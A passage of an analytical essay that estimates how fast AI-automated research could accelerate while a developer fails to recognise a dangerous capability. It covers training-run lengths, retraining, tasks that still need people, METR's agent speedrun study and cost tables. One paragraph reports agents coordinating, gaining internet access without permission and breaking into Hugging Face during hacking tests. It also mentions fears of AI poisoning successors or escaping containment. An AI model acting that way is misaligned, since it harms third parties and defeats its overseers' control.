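A *round* here means the time from one finished model to a finished successor that it helped develop. A six-month detection delay could fit at most two rounds of three months each, or eight of three weeks each. The 118 days of Anthropic's possible miss could fit one three-month round or five three-week rounds.

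Suppose each round makes research 10% faster. Two rounds raise the pace by 21%, and eight raise it by 114%. To match the eight rounds, each of the two longer rounds would have to raise the pace by 46%.

Shorter rounds usually bring smaller gains because less research goes into each new model, but they still help because the developer uses each gain sooner. The table shows how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles in 180 days, based on the growth equation with fully automated research, fixed compute, returns to research (r) of 1.2 and λ of 0.6. In this calculation, the AI researchers improve only when the developer finishes a new model, which incorporates everything discovered by then.

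| Time to first doubling with continuous improvement | No new model | Three-month rounds | Three-week rounds | Continuous improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 11 days | 5.4 | 8.2 | 18 | no limit |

The length of a training round hardly matters when research is slow, but it matters a great deal at the faster pace, which is close to Forethought's median guess for full automation. The largest figures are unrealistic because the calculation ignores any limit on how much software can improve, but training time clearly constrains fast progress more than slow progress.

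### Current runs and releases

Companies rarely publish how long their largest training runs take. In March 2025, Forethought estimated about three months, near the low end of the 90 to 165 days that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also analyzed 38 large language models and found that the training time of frontier models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, is much smaller but better documented. According to its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), it took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s to get from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. Pretraining and related stages took about 47 of those days. *Post-training*, which turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant or problem solver, took the other nine, including about five for the final reinforcement learning runs. The team then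 continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1.

Smaller experiments finish sooner. In *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), reinforcement learning runs on models with 4 to 30 billion parameters took between 14 and 50 hours each.

Releases have become more frequent. In March 2025, Forethought put the gap between frontier models at one to two years. In 2026, OpenAI had at least three launches in about seven months. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions one in February, followed by GPT-5.6 and the then-forthcoming Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

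Release dates are a poor guide to the number of rounds, though. Several releases can share one pretrained model, and a new release may not be better at everything. The blogger Simon Willison noted in September that Astra scored the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index of intelligence but much better on hacking tests. The two training runs that Anthropic finished between July and November may not amount to two rounds either. If the earlier one began before the July models were ready, those models could have influenced only its later stages.

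### How Eth and Davidson treat retraining

Eth and Davidson argue that retraining would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. A developer can use part of each efficiency gain to finish the next run sooner. In their example, efficiency improves 30-fold, and the developer uses a factor of three to shorten a two-month run and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.

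If each run takes k times as long as the one before, with k below 1, the total time for any number of runs stays below:

length of first run / (1 − k)

If the first run takes two months and each later run takes k times as long as the one before, an infinite series of runs would take 20 months in total when k is 0.9 and eight months when k is 0.75. Most of those runs come at the very end. In the first six months, the developer would finish three runs at a k of 0.9 and four at 0.75, compared with three if the runs never got shorter. The argument therefore shows that an explosion is possible in principle, but it makes little difference to a delay of a few months.

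Davidson estimates the slowdown from retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He assumes that, without retraining, software must double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the developer needs a sixth doubling to halve the length of its training runs, so acceleration takes 20% longer. In a more extreme case, where one doubling would be enough without retraining, the developer needs two, and acceleration takes twice as long.

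The figure of five is based on an r of about 2.5, a typical value among the cases in which Forethought expects acceleration. At Forethought's overall median r of 1.2, the same formula gives 20 doublings without retraining and 21 with it. Retraining adds only 5% because progress hardly accelerates at that value of r even without it.

This calculation assumes that runs have been getting shorter all along as research sped up. Davidson also built a spreadsheet for the case where full automation arrives while runs are still long and software is doubling about every month. The table shows how many months pass before software improves without limit.

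| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. Part of the slowdown comes from waiting for training to finish, and part comes from scarce compute, because the version with retraining uses half of the compute for training and only half for finding better algorithms. The spreadsheet also has training continue on the same model instead of starting from scratch, which favors the developer.

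The early months matter most for a missed designation. In the spreadsheet with retraining, the model's effective training compute, and with it the AI researchers' productivity, grows 1.6-fold in 60 days, 2.5-fold in 100 days and 13-fold in 200 days. (The accompanying text gives higher figures than the table, including a 100-fold rise after 200 days.) Without retraining, the same assumptions produce an explosion in about five months. The consequences for a developer that took six months to notice would therefore be very different with and without retraining.

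Forethought's later simulations seem to contradict this, but they provide little evidence about how much a developer could achieve before its next model was ready, because they never make the AI researchers wait for a particular run. When Forethought added retraining, the chance of at least three years of progress within four months stayed at 41%, and the chance of at least ten years rose from 12% to 14%. Forethought says its guess for the initial speed-up already includes training time, and the added rule only changes how quickly progress speeds up or slows down afterwards.

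### Ways to shorten the wait

The simplest option is a shorter run, but on the same chips a three-week run uses less than a quarter of the compute of a three-month run. By the measure Cunningham and colleagues use, this would lower the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 9.5 points, more than half the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Algorithms would have to become 4.3 times as efficient to make up for it, which takes about 19 months if efficiency doubles every nine months. A developer with more chips could instead spread the run over them. Davidson assumes that training can be split up this way and warns that retraining could slow progress much more if it can't.

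The growth in training times suggests that developers have so far preferred more capable models to faster runs. They might choose differently if research sped up. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little sense, because a developer that started later could use better chips and algorithms. In the simplest version of this trade-off, the best length is:

1 / (growth rate of software efficiency + growth rate of hardware efficiency)

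Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. The formula then gives a best run length of 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) years, or 8.6 months. If software progressed 2.8 times as fast, as METR's estimate for Anthropic might imply, the best length would fall to about three and a half months. Faster research therefore gives developers a reason to shorten their runs, but this rate wouldn't justify three-week runs.

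Post-training is a more promising way to keep rounds short, because the developer reuses its pretrained model. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* calls large-scale reinforcement learning the dominant way to improve models at this stage. The improvement in Olmo 3.1, for example, took three weeks of extra training on 224 GPUs. That training used about 12% as much chip time as pretraining but took almost half as many days. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise describes this kind of training as limited more by time than by compute.

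A round of post-training also includes finding a good recipe. The same textbook reports that the team behind Tülu 3, an earlier family of models, ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on small models. One successful extension also doesn't show that a developer could repeat it eight times. Forethought suspects that returns might diminish strongly as long as the underlying pretrained model stays the same.

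Some improvements need no training. A developer can write better prompts, give a model better tools or reduce the numerical precision of its calculations to make it run faster. The developer can apply such a change to all its AI researchers almost immediately, although testing it requires inference compute. There is good evidence that individual changes work. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single innovations in prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning often gave a model the same benefit as five times the training compute, at least on particular kinds of task. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol improved the efficiency of its own inference.

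The evidence for a long series of such gains is much weaker. Eth and Davidson also cite an informal estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability has halved about every 3.6 months since 2021. But that decline partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, and developers probably achieved much of it by training better small models. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers might learn to modify parts of existing models or abandon today's lengthy training, but these ideas are untested.

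Developers can also overlap their runs, and apparently do. On 28 August, days before releasing Astra, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of it. Overlap produces models more often, but it doesn't make any discovery useful sooner. A developer that starts a three-month run every month will finish a model every month, but each model can contribute fully only to runs that start after it is ready. In six months, there is still time for a chain of at most two successors. If the runs share a fixed stock of chips, each one also takes longer or produces a weaker model.

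### How much training time limits a miss

Training time alone doesn't prevent acceleration, even if runs never get shorter. In the first row of the table of rounds, the first three-month round raises efficiency by 69% and the next by 74%, because better AI researchers make more progress on each new model. A fixed run length rules out completing infinitely many rounds in a finite time, but no real developer could do that anyway.

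During a detection delay, however, a large slowdown can have almost the same effect as prevention. If useful improvements require new pretraining, a four-month delay allows about one round, which leaves little time for gains to compound. If post-training is enough, five rounds could fit. The sceptic's third premise is therefore plausible for pretraining but weak for post-training and for changes that need no training.

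Anthropic's new 14-day wait would lengthen each round whether or not anyone had recognised the capability. If it applied to every updated model, a three-week round would take five weeks, and the number of rounds possible in six months would fall from eight to five. A 60-day wait, the minimum Amodei recommended, would reduce the number to two.

Rounds also take longer when the model has to learn slow tasks, because each step of reinforcement learning has to wait until the model has attempted a batch of them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, found that producing these attempts took most of the time. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model spent 87% of its time generating answers during a typical step of the costly second stage, which lasted about 15 minutes. The average answer was about 3,700 tokens long (a token is a word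 or part of a word), but a few reached the limit of 16,384 and accounted for most of the wait. More chips would let a developer generate more answers at once, but would do much less to speed up the longest one.

That run needed 300 steps and took about three days. If each attempt took eight hours, as a substantial programming project might, 300 steps would take 100 days. At 120 hours per attempt, the time limit in TasteVal, even 100 steps would take 500 days.

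Developers can shorten these times by updating a model before the slowest attempts finish, although it then learns partly from the behaviour of an older version. They can also train on short tasks and hope that the skills carry over to long ones. Faster inference helps when most of the time goes to generating text, but not when it goes to waiting for an experiment to finish. An undetected capability could therefore compound fastest in work such as coding and making models run faster, where a computer can check an attempt within minutes. Training directly on choosing and interpreting long experiments would be too slow for many rounds to finish before the developer noticed the capability.

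## Research work that still needs people

The sceptic's fourth premise is that some research work still needs people. How much this limits a speed-up from AI depends on how much work people must still do and whether more of one kind of work can make up for less of another.

### A model of research tasks

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled this problem for the whole economy. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI applies their model to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He treats research as many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. The elasticity σ describes how easily one task can replace another. When AI labour is plentiful on the tasks that AI can do, σ also describes how easily that labour, and the inference compute it runs on, can replace people. σ does not cover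 experimental compute. Tadepalli assumes that σ is below 1, so every task is essential.

Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and supplies unlimited labour for them. The developer then moves all its people to the other half, where each task gets twice as many people as before. If σ is 0, research advances only as fast as its scarcest task, so research effort doubles and can rise no further. If σ is higher, the abundant work on AI's half makes up for some of the scarcity in the other half. In general, research effort cannot exceed this multiple of what the same people would achieve without AI:

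(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 75% | 4 | 35 | 3,480 |
| 90% | 10 | 366 | 763,000 |

Tadepalli uses 0.61 as his central value for σ, within a range from 0 to 0.83. He took the value from an Epoch AI model of automation because nobody has measured σ for research tasks. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the 10% left to people limits research effort to ten times its old level if σ is 0, but to 366 times if σ is 0.61.

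The higher limits also require far more AI labour than a developer may have. With σ at 0.61, the same model gives these levels of research effort:

| AI labour relative to human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 |

If AI can do only half of research tasks, a developer gets most of the possible gain from the first tenfold increase in AI labour. If AI can do 90%, the supply of AI labour is the tighter limit at first, and the tasks left for people start to matter much later.

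With λ at 0.6 to allow for duplicated work, research can go at most 1.5 times as fast if effort can only double, and at most 2.9 times as fast if effort can only grow 5.9-fold. METR's central estimate for Anthropic implied that software research had become about 2.8 times as fast. In this model, AI labour could explain all of that speedup only if AI did at least 82% of research tasks with σ at 0, or about half of them with σ at 0.61.

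### Why automation and cheaper AI are both necessary

Tadepalli finds that two conditions must hold for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. The share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough, and the amount of research that AI can do on each chip must grow fast enough.

Automating more tasks and making AI cheaper to run cannot substitute for each other. A developer with 100 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 400 more would have the equivalent of only 500 researchers, even if AI learned to do every task. It could not get beyond that without making AI cheaper to run, and new ideas would keep getting harder to find. If AI instead became a thousand times cheaper to run but could still do only half of the tasks, the other half would limit research effort to 5.9 times its old level at a σ of 0.61, however many AI researchers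 the chips could support.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return to research, like the r of earlier models. If cumulative research effort doubles, the amount of AI labour that the chips supply must more than double, and so must the limit set by the tasks left for people. He estimates the two returns from past growth rates, measured in logarithms:

running-cost return = growth in AI work per chip / growth in research staff

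automation return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth in research staff)

Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so he estimates indirectly how the share of work that only people can do is shrinking. He uses METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half of the time. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the task lengths in METR's collection that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that remained for people. He counts only the growth that came from better software, because the conditions concern a developer with a fixed supply of chips.

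| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI work per chip | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Growth in research staff | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9 to 3.2 |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 46% | 31% to 71% |
| Remaining human work taken over per doubling | 60% | 30% to 73% |
| σ between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

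The central values give a running-cost return of 1.07, just above 1, and an automation return of about 3.5. Tadepalli also drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. The automation condition held in 85% of the draws, the running-cost condition in 56%, and both in 49%. The running-cost return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws, so on these figures the price of AI labour is more likely than the tasks AI cannot do to stop an acceleration.

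The 49% is a share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. He calls the evidence too noisy to support a precise probability. The result depends mostly on how fast AI work per chip is growing. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for this growth met both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Estimates of the growth rate from his four sources differ by more than a factor of ten. He gives half the weight to the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test, which suggests 3.2-fold growth a year after allowing for better hardware. Another source is the scale-independent progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured, which is only about 9% a year. Used alone, that figure would put the running-cost return at about 0.1.

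The model also leaves out experimental compute. Its chips only run AI researchers, who never need chips to test an idea. A developer could therefore meet both conditions and still have too little compute for experiments. Tadepalli's highest value for research inputs does account for experiments indirectly, because it includes growth in experimental compute as well as staff. With that value and his central estimate for AI work per chip, the running-cost return falls to 0.8. On the other hand, the model may understate the value of AI with better research judgement than any person. Tadepalli counts that only as cheaper labour on the same task, but it might let a developer learn more from each experiment.

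Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, is more optimistic about costs. It estimates that current models complete tasks at their time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this percentage has not risen as models took on longer tasks. If so, cost would rarely stop a developer from giving AI a task it can do. But a low price today doesn't ensure the running-cost condition holds, because a self-sustaining acceleration needs the price to keep falling.

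The 60% figure in the automation estimate comes from only 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. According to Globaia, METR put the best time horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. At a horizon of 16 hours, Tadepalli's formula implies that AI can already do about 88% of the work in a collection like METR's. But real research includes projects that take months, and METR's tasks have clearer goals and need less context than most real work. Tadepalli avoids part of this problem by relying on the growth rate rather than the level, but the rate at which AI takes over day-long tasks may be a poor guide to how quickly it will take over month-long ones.

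### Weak links

Economists call tasks that hold back everything else *weak links*. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the idea to explain why decades of automation have not led to explosive growth in the American economy. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3 for the whole economy. At that value, unlimited productivity in tasks that account for a third of GDP would raise output by only 18%. They also estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth in American business since then would not have happened. Most growth came from using machines for more tasks, because better machines for the same tasks would soon have stopped helping much.

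Their formula gives a smaller gain from a fixed set of automated tasks than Tadepalli's because it leaves output on the other tasks unchanged. Tadepalli assumes that people whose work AI has taken over move to the tasks that remain. If AI does half of the tasks and σ is 0.61, research effort can rise at most 5.9-fold if people move and threefold if they don't. If AI does 90% of them, the limits are 366-fold and 37-fold. An engineer who no longer has to write code may not be much good at choosing experiments, and a company needs time to reorganise, so for a detection delay of a few months the true limit probably lies between the two.

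Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. If people eventually have no essential tasks left, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. Until then, the economy looks much the same whether or not some tasks will always need people. In their slower simulation, based on American business as a whole, the two cases are indistinguishable for 75 years.

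Critics mostly accept this arithmetic but dispute how fast automation will come. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The blogger expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.

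The critics' point is stronger for AI research than for the economy, because almost all of the work happens on computers. Tadepalli's central values imply that the share of research only people can do shrinks by about a third in four months with chips held fixed. If that share began at half, it would fall to 34%, and the limit on research effort would rise from 5.9 to 16 at a σ of 0.61, or from 2 to about 3 at a σ of 0. A limit that looks reassuring when a developer first misses a capability could therefore be much weaker by the time the developer discovers the miss. This assumes that AI makes steady progress on the remaining tasks, an assumption that the 15 long tasks support poorly.

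In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives an example of research work that may remain for people: computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He also warns that weak links can slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, since an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain. A model that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system, even if a lack of good hypotheses kept it from accelerating research.

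### What agents can do alone

In July 2026, METR (2026) tested how far AI agents can improve an algorithm without human help. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The contest suits this test because progress has been regular and some of its inventions have spread to much larger models. One of them, a training method called Muon, is now widely used.

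METR compared people and agents using an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. To estimate what people achieve, METR interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model judge the effort behind each record. Both methods gave a very rough estimate of 16 hours of work for each 1% cut in training time, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost had stayed surprisingly stable while the training time halved.

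METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each and 32 H100s to try to beat a record of about 86 seconds set in March. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up in a repeat test. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 made the largest real improvement, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 made one of about 1%. At the estimated human rate, Opus 4.8's improvement was equal to about 24 hours of one person's work.

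The newer models kept finding improvements as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget added only about the same gain as the last. The gains later nearly stopped, with METR's figures implying that GPT-5.5 had achieved about 0.92% after $2,300 and 0.94% after $9,400.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the two best models' improvements, but the ones he would have accepted accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speed-up. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, which the model found by studying where its training runs lost time. He described most of the other changes as "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful on other models. Some were tricks that worked only for the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the required score.

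The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of what a 1% improvement costs people. At $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs. METR thinks a better set-up would have wasted less on them, but doubts that this would have raised the final speed-up by much. The human contestants had spent little on chips, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". In this contest, at least, poor ideas seem to have limited the agents more than a shortage of experiments did.

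METR's results may understate what AI can do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that Opus 5, released after the models in the study, scored 30.2% on a test of solving unfamiliar games, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. It also notes that the study covers only AI working alone, while most researchers work with AI. An earlier note by METR (2026) counted four contest records credited to agents by April, and these had used up some of the improvements that agents find easily.

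### Running more agents

Running an agent twice may not double the gain, even if the agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare research to picking apples with a robot that works fast but can't reach the top of the tree. A second robot of the same height would speed up the picking, but it couldn't reach the top apples either.

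If h is the share of improvements within the agents' reach, their model is:

improvements left = h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find improvements. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so it has no effect on improvements that agents cannot find.

Suppose 100 improvements remain and agents can reach 30 of them. Each month, the agents find half of what remains of those 30, while a human team working separately finds 5% of all the improvements it has not yet found. After one month, the agents have found 15 and the people five. The people overtake the agents in the seventh month, when they have found 30 and the agents slightly fewer. Twice as many agents would find 22 or 23 in the first month, but they would never find more than 30.

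On this model, a new AI system produces a burst of progress, then research returns to the pace people can sustain. The next burst comes when a better system can find improvements that the previous one could not. A developer that failed to recognise a model's ability would lose most of that model's contribution early on, and further delay would add little to the loss unless the model could have helped build a more capable successor. Progress would become self-sustaining if each doubling of agents' abilities let them more than double the next generation's abilities. That would require many undiscovered improvements just beyond the current agents' reach, and nobody knows how many there are.

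Examples from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with AI agents making quick but shallow gains. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small language model for about two days. The agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements himself, but he did not consider them novel research. In the NanoGPT contest, two of the AI contributions cut training time by about 1% each, while Muon, an optimizer invented by people, cut it by 21%. In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty put the value of an agent in March 2026 at about a week of professional work. In another, they put it at about a month, but describe that figure as a very loose reading of the evidence.

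Their model covers AI agents that work alone, but not those that make people faster. It also assumes that human discoveries do not give agents new things to improve, though in practice they do. For instance, if people invent a new type of network, agents can start tuning it. With frequent releases and constant changes to the software around the models, the separate bursts could look like steady acceleration.

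### What AI companies report

Work inside AI companies is less well defined than a contest, and most of the evidence on it comes from the companies themselves. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents were doing significant engineering work there. Anthropic said its staff merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents have more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers. His lower bound is far below eight because researchers do much besides write code.

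The extra code has made code review a new bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that people at Anthropic could no longer review code as fast as Claude produced it. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process leaves the overall speed limited by the slowest remaining part. The law is the σ = 0 case of Tadepalli's limit. Code review might not stay a bottleneck for long, since a company can let AI do more of it. But a developer that has missed a dangerous capability might hand over more of the reviewing without the safeguards it would otherwise require.

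In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic reports that the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided its work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

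If AI could do only 26% of research tasks, Tadepalli's model would limit research effort to about 2.2 times its old level at a σ of 0.61, and software research to about 1.6 times its old pace. METR's central estimate for Anthropic implied 2.8 times. The difference may arise because AI also speeds up a lot of work that people still lead. METR's estimate could also be too high, or tasks could replace one another more easily than Tadepalli assumes. In any of these cases, the share of research that AI leads is a poor guide to how much research has accelerated. The share's growth is more worrying than its level, because a developer relying on February's figure in August would have been badly out of date.

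OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September, says that the company's own measurements show it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. An agent's speed matters less than staff attention if the agent has to wait for someone to notice a problem.

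Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects human attention to remain scarce. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but only some people gain more from 30 or 40, and few could think of useful work for 300. Similar agents also tend to propose similar ideas. He thinks the final bottleneck will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. An AI that directed other agents could relieve the shortage of human attention, but Lambert expects it to run into the same problem soon.

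Lambert also doubts that success on a single measure carries over to building a leading model. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and improving one score can harm a model's other abilities. Company leaders must also decide which projects get chips, and Lambert doubts that they would let AI systems allocate billions of dollars of compute. But they could choose to do so, and a company that did not recognise how capable its models had become could hand over more decisions without seeing the risk.

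Better evidence on which work still needs people would require a common way to describe research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a shared list of tasks, modelled on the American government's database of occupations. Companies could use it to report where AI helps and to sort their records of AI use into categories such as writing code for experiments or deciding which experiment to run next. Anthropic has its own list of 378 categories but has published only the overall shares. The individual ratings would show whether AI is making progress on the work that people still lead or only on tasks it was already good at.

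## What the limits imply for the cost of a missed designation

Research can continue after a designation, but under stronger safeguards. One way to measure the cost of a miss is therefore to count the software progress the developer makes during the detection delay beyond what it would have made without AI. This progress is measured in years of software progress at the old pace. If software accounts for half of AI progress, one such year equals six months of overall progress. The time needed to install safeguards doesn't count, because the developer would have needed it even without a miss.

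METR's estimates allow a rough calculation of the extra progress during Anthropic's possible miss. If overall progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, 118 days of undetected research produced 106 more days' worth of progress than the old pace would have. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives 35 to 236 days. Counting only the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, about 80% of the total, reduces the central figure to 85 days. These figures are inferred from METR's estimates and are not published findings. They assume a steady pace, and the extra progress counts as a cost only if the July models had crossed the threshold.

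The measure leaves out any harm that the unrecognised model does directly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that misaligned AI systems could "poison" the development of their successors or escape the environments meant to contain them. It cites an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents separate hacking tests. Agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A shortage of compute for experiments does not prevent this kind of harm. The measure also leaves out the benefits of faster progress, such as earlier medical cures.

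### A worked illustration

We can use the growth equation to calculate how the cost rises with delay. The example below is an illustration, not a forecast, and its results do not come from a published study.

Let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.5, and let algorithmic efficiency initially triple each year without AI. The number of human researchers and the stock of compute stay fixed. An unrecognised model multiplies research labour tenfold, after which the supply of AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency. Labour has a weight of s in research effort and compute has the rest. With efficiency starting at 1, the equation becomes:

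growth rate of A = ln 3 × (10A)^(0.6s) × A^(−0.5)

To simplify it, let k = 0.6s − 0.5 and G = ln 3 × 10^(0.6s). The growth rate is then G × A^k, and after t years:

ln A = −(1/k) ln(1 − kGt)

If research needs only labour, s is 1 and there is *no bottleneck*. When s is 0.5, labour and compute matter equally, so compute is a *partial bottleneck*. When s is 0, extra labour adds nothing, so compute is a *full bottleneck*.

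With no bottleneck, k is 0.1 and G is 4.37. After six months, ln A is 2.47, and dividing by ln 3 gives 2.25 years of progress at the initial pace. Without AI, the developer would have made only 0.44 years of progress, because ideas get harder to find and neither staff nor compute is growing. The cost of the missed designation is the difference, 1.8 years.

| Detection delay | No bottleneck | Partial bottleneck | Full bottleneck |
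|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.82 years | 0.24 years | 0 |
| 6 months | 1.8 years | 0.46 years | 0 |
| 12 months | 4.4 years | 0.86 years | 0 |
| 18 months | 8.6 years | 1.2 years | 0 |

Doubling the delay from six months to twelve multiplies the cost by about 2.5 if there is no bottleneck, but by less than two if the bottleneck is partial. With no bottleneck, each month of delay adds about three months of lost progress to the cost at the start and more than six after a year. With a partial bottleneck, it adds one month at the start and about three weeks after a year.

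The no-bottleneck figures become unrealistic for long delays, since the formula reaches infinity after 27 months. At 18 months, progress in the illustration is almost 12 times as fast as today, which is close to a published calculation. Chan and colleagues find that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if r is between 1.2 and 1.9 and there is no other bottleneck.

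The results depend on the assumptions, so the next table varies them one at a time and gives the cost in years. With a full bottleneck, the cost remains zero in every row.

| Change to the illustration | No bottleneck, 6 months | No bottleneck, 12 months | Partial bottleneck, 6 months | Partial bottleneck, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 4.4 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| No improved model arrives during the delay | 0.90 | 1.3 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
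| AI only doubles research labour | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| AI multiplies research labour 900-fold | no limit | no limit | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find more slowly (β = 0.25) | 3.3 | no limit | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Ideas get harder to find faster (β = 0.6) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.43 | 0.77 |

Even with no bottleneck, half of the six-month cost comes from the unrecognised model itself and would arise without an improved successor. The time spent waiting for training runs can therefore reduce the cost of a short delay, but not remove it.

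In the last row, a β of 0.6 makes r exactly 1, which removes self-sustaining acceleration. Yet the six-month cost with no bottleneck only falls from 1.8 years to 1.6. Small differences may determine whether research eventually explodes. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli calculates from his central estimates that cutting the returns from cheaper AI labour by about 6% would rule out an explosion. Such a cut would hardly affect the cost of a few months' delay, which depends much more on how much labour the model adds and how severely compute limits that labour.

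### Where values of σ between 0 and 1 fit

The illustration assumes s is constant, as it is when σ is 1. If σ were 0.71 and the weights were equal, s would fall from 0.5 to 0.28 once AI had multiplied labour tenfold.

Repeating the calculation with the CES function and equal weights gives these costs:

| Elasticity of substitution | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
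| σ = 0.5 | 0.17 years | 0.28 years |
| σ = 0.71 | 0.30 years | 0.52 years |
| σ = 0.83 | 0.37 years | 0.66 years |
| σ = 1 | 0.46 years | 0.86 years |

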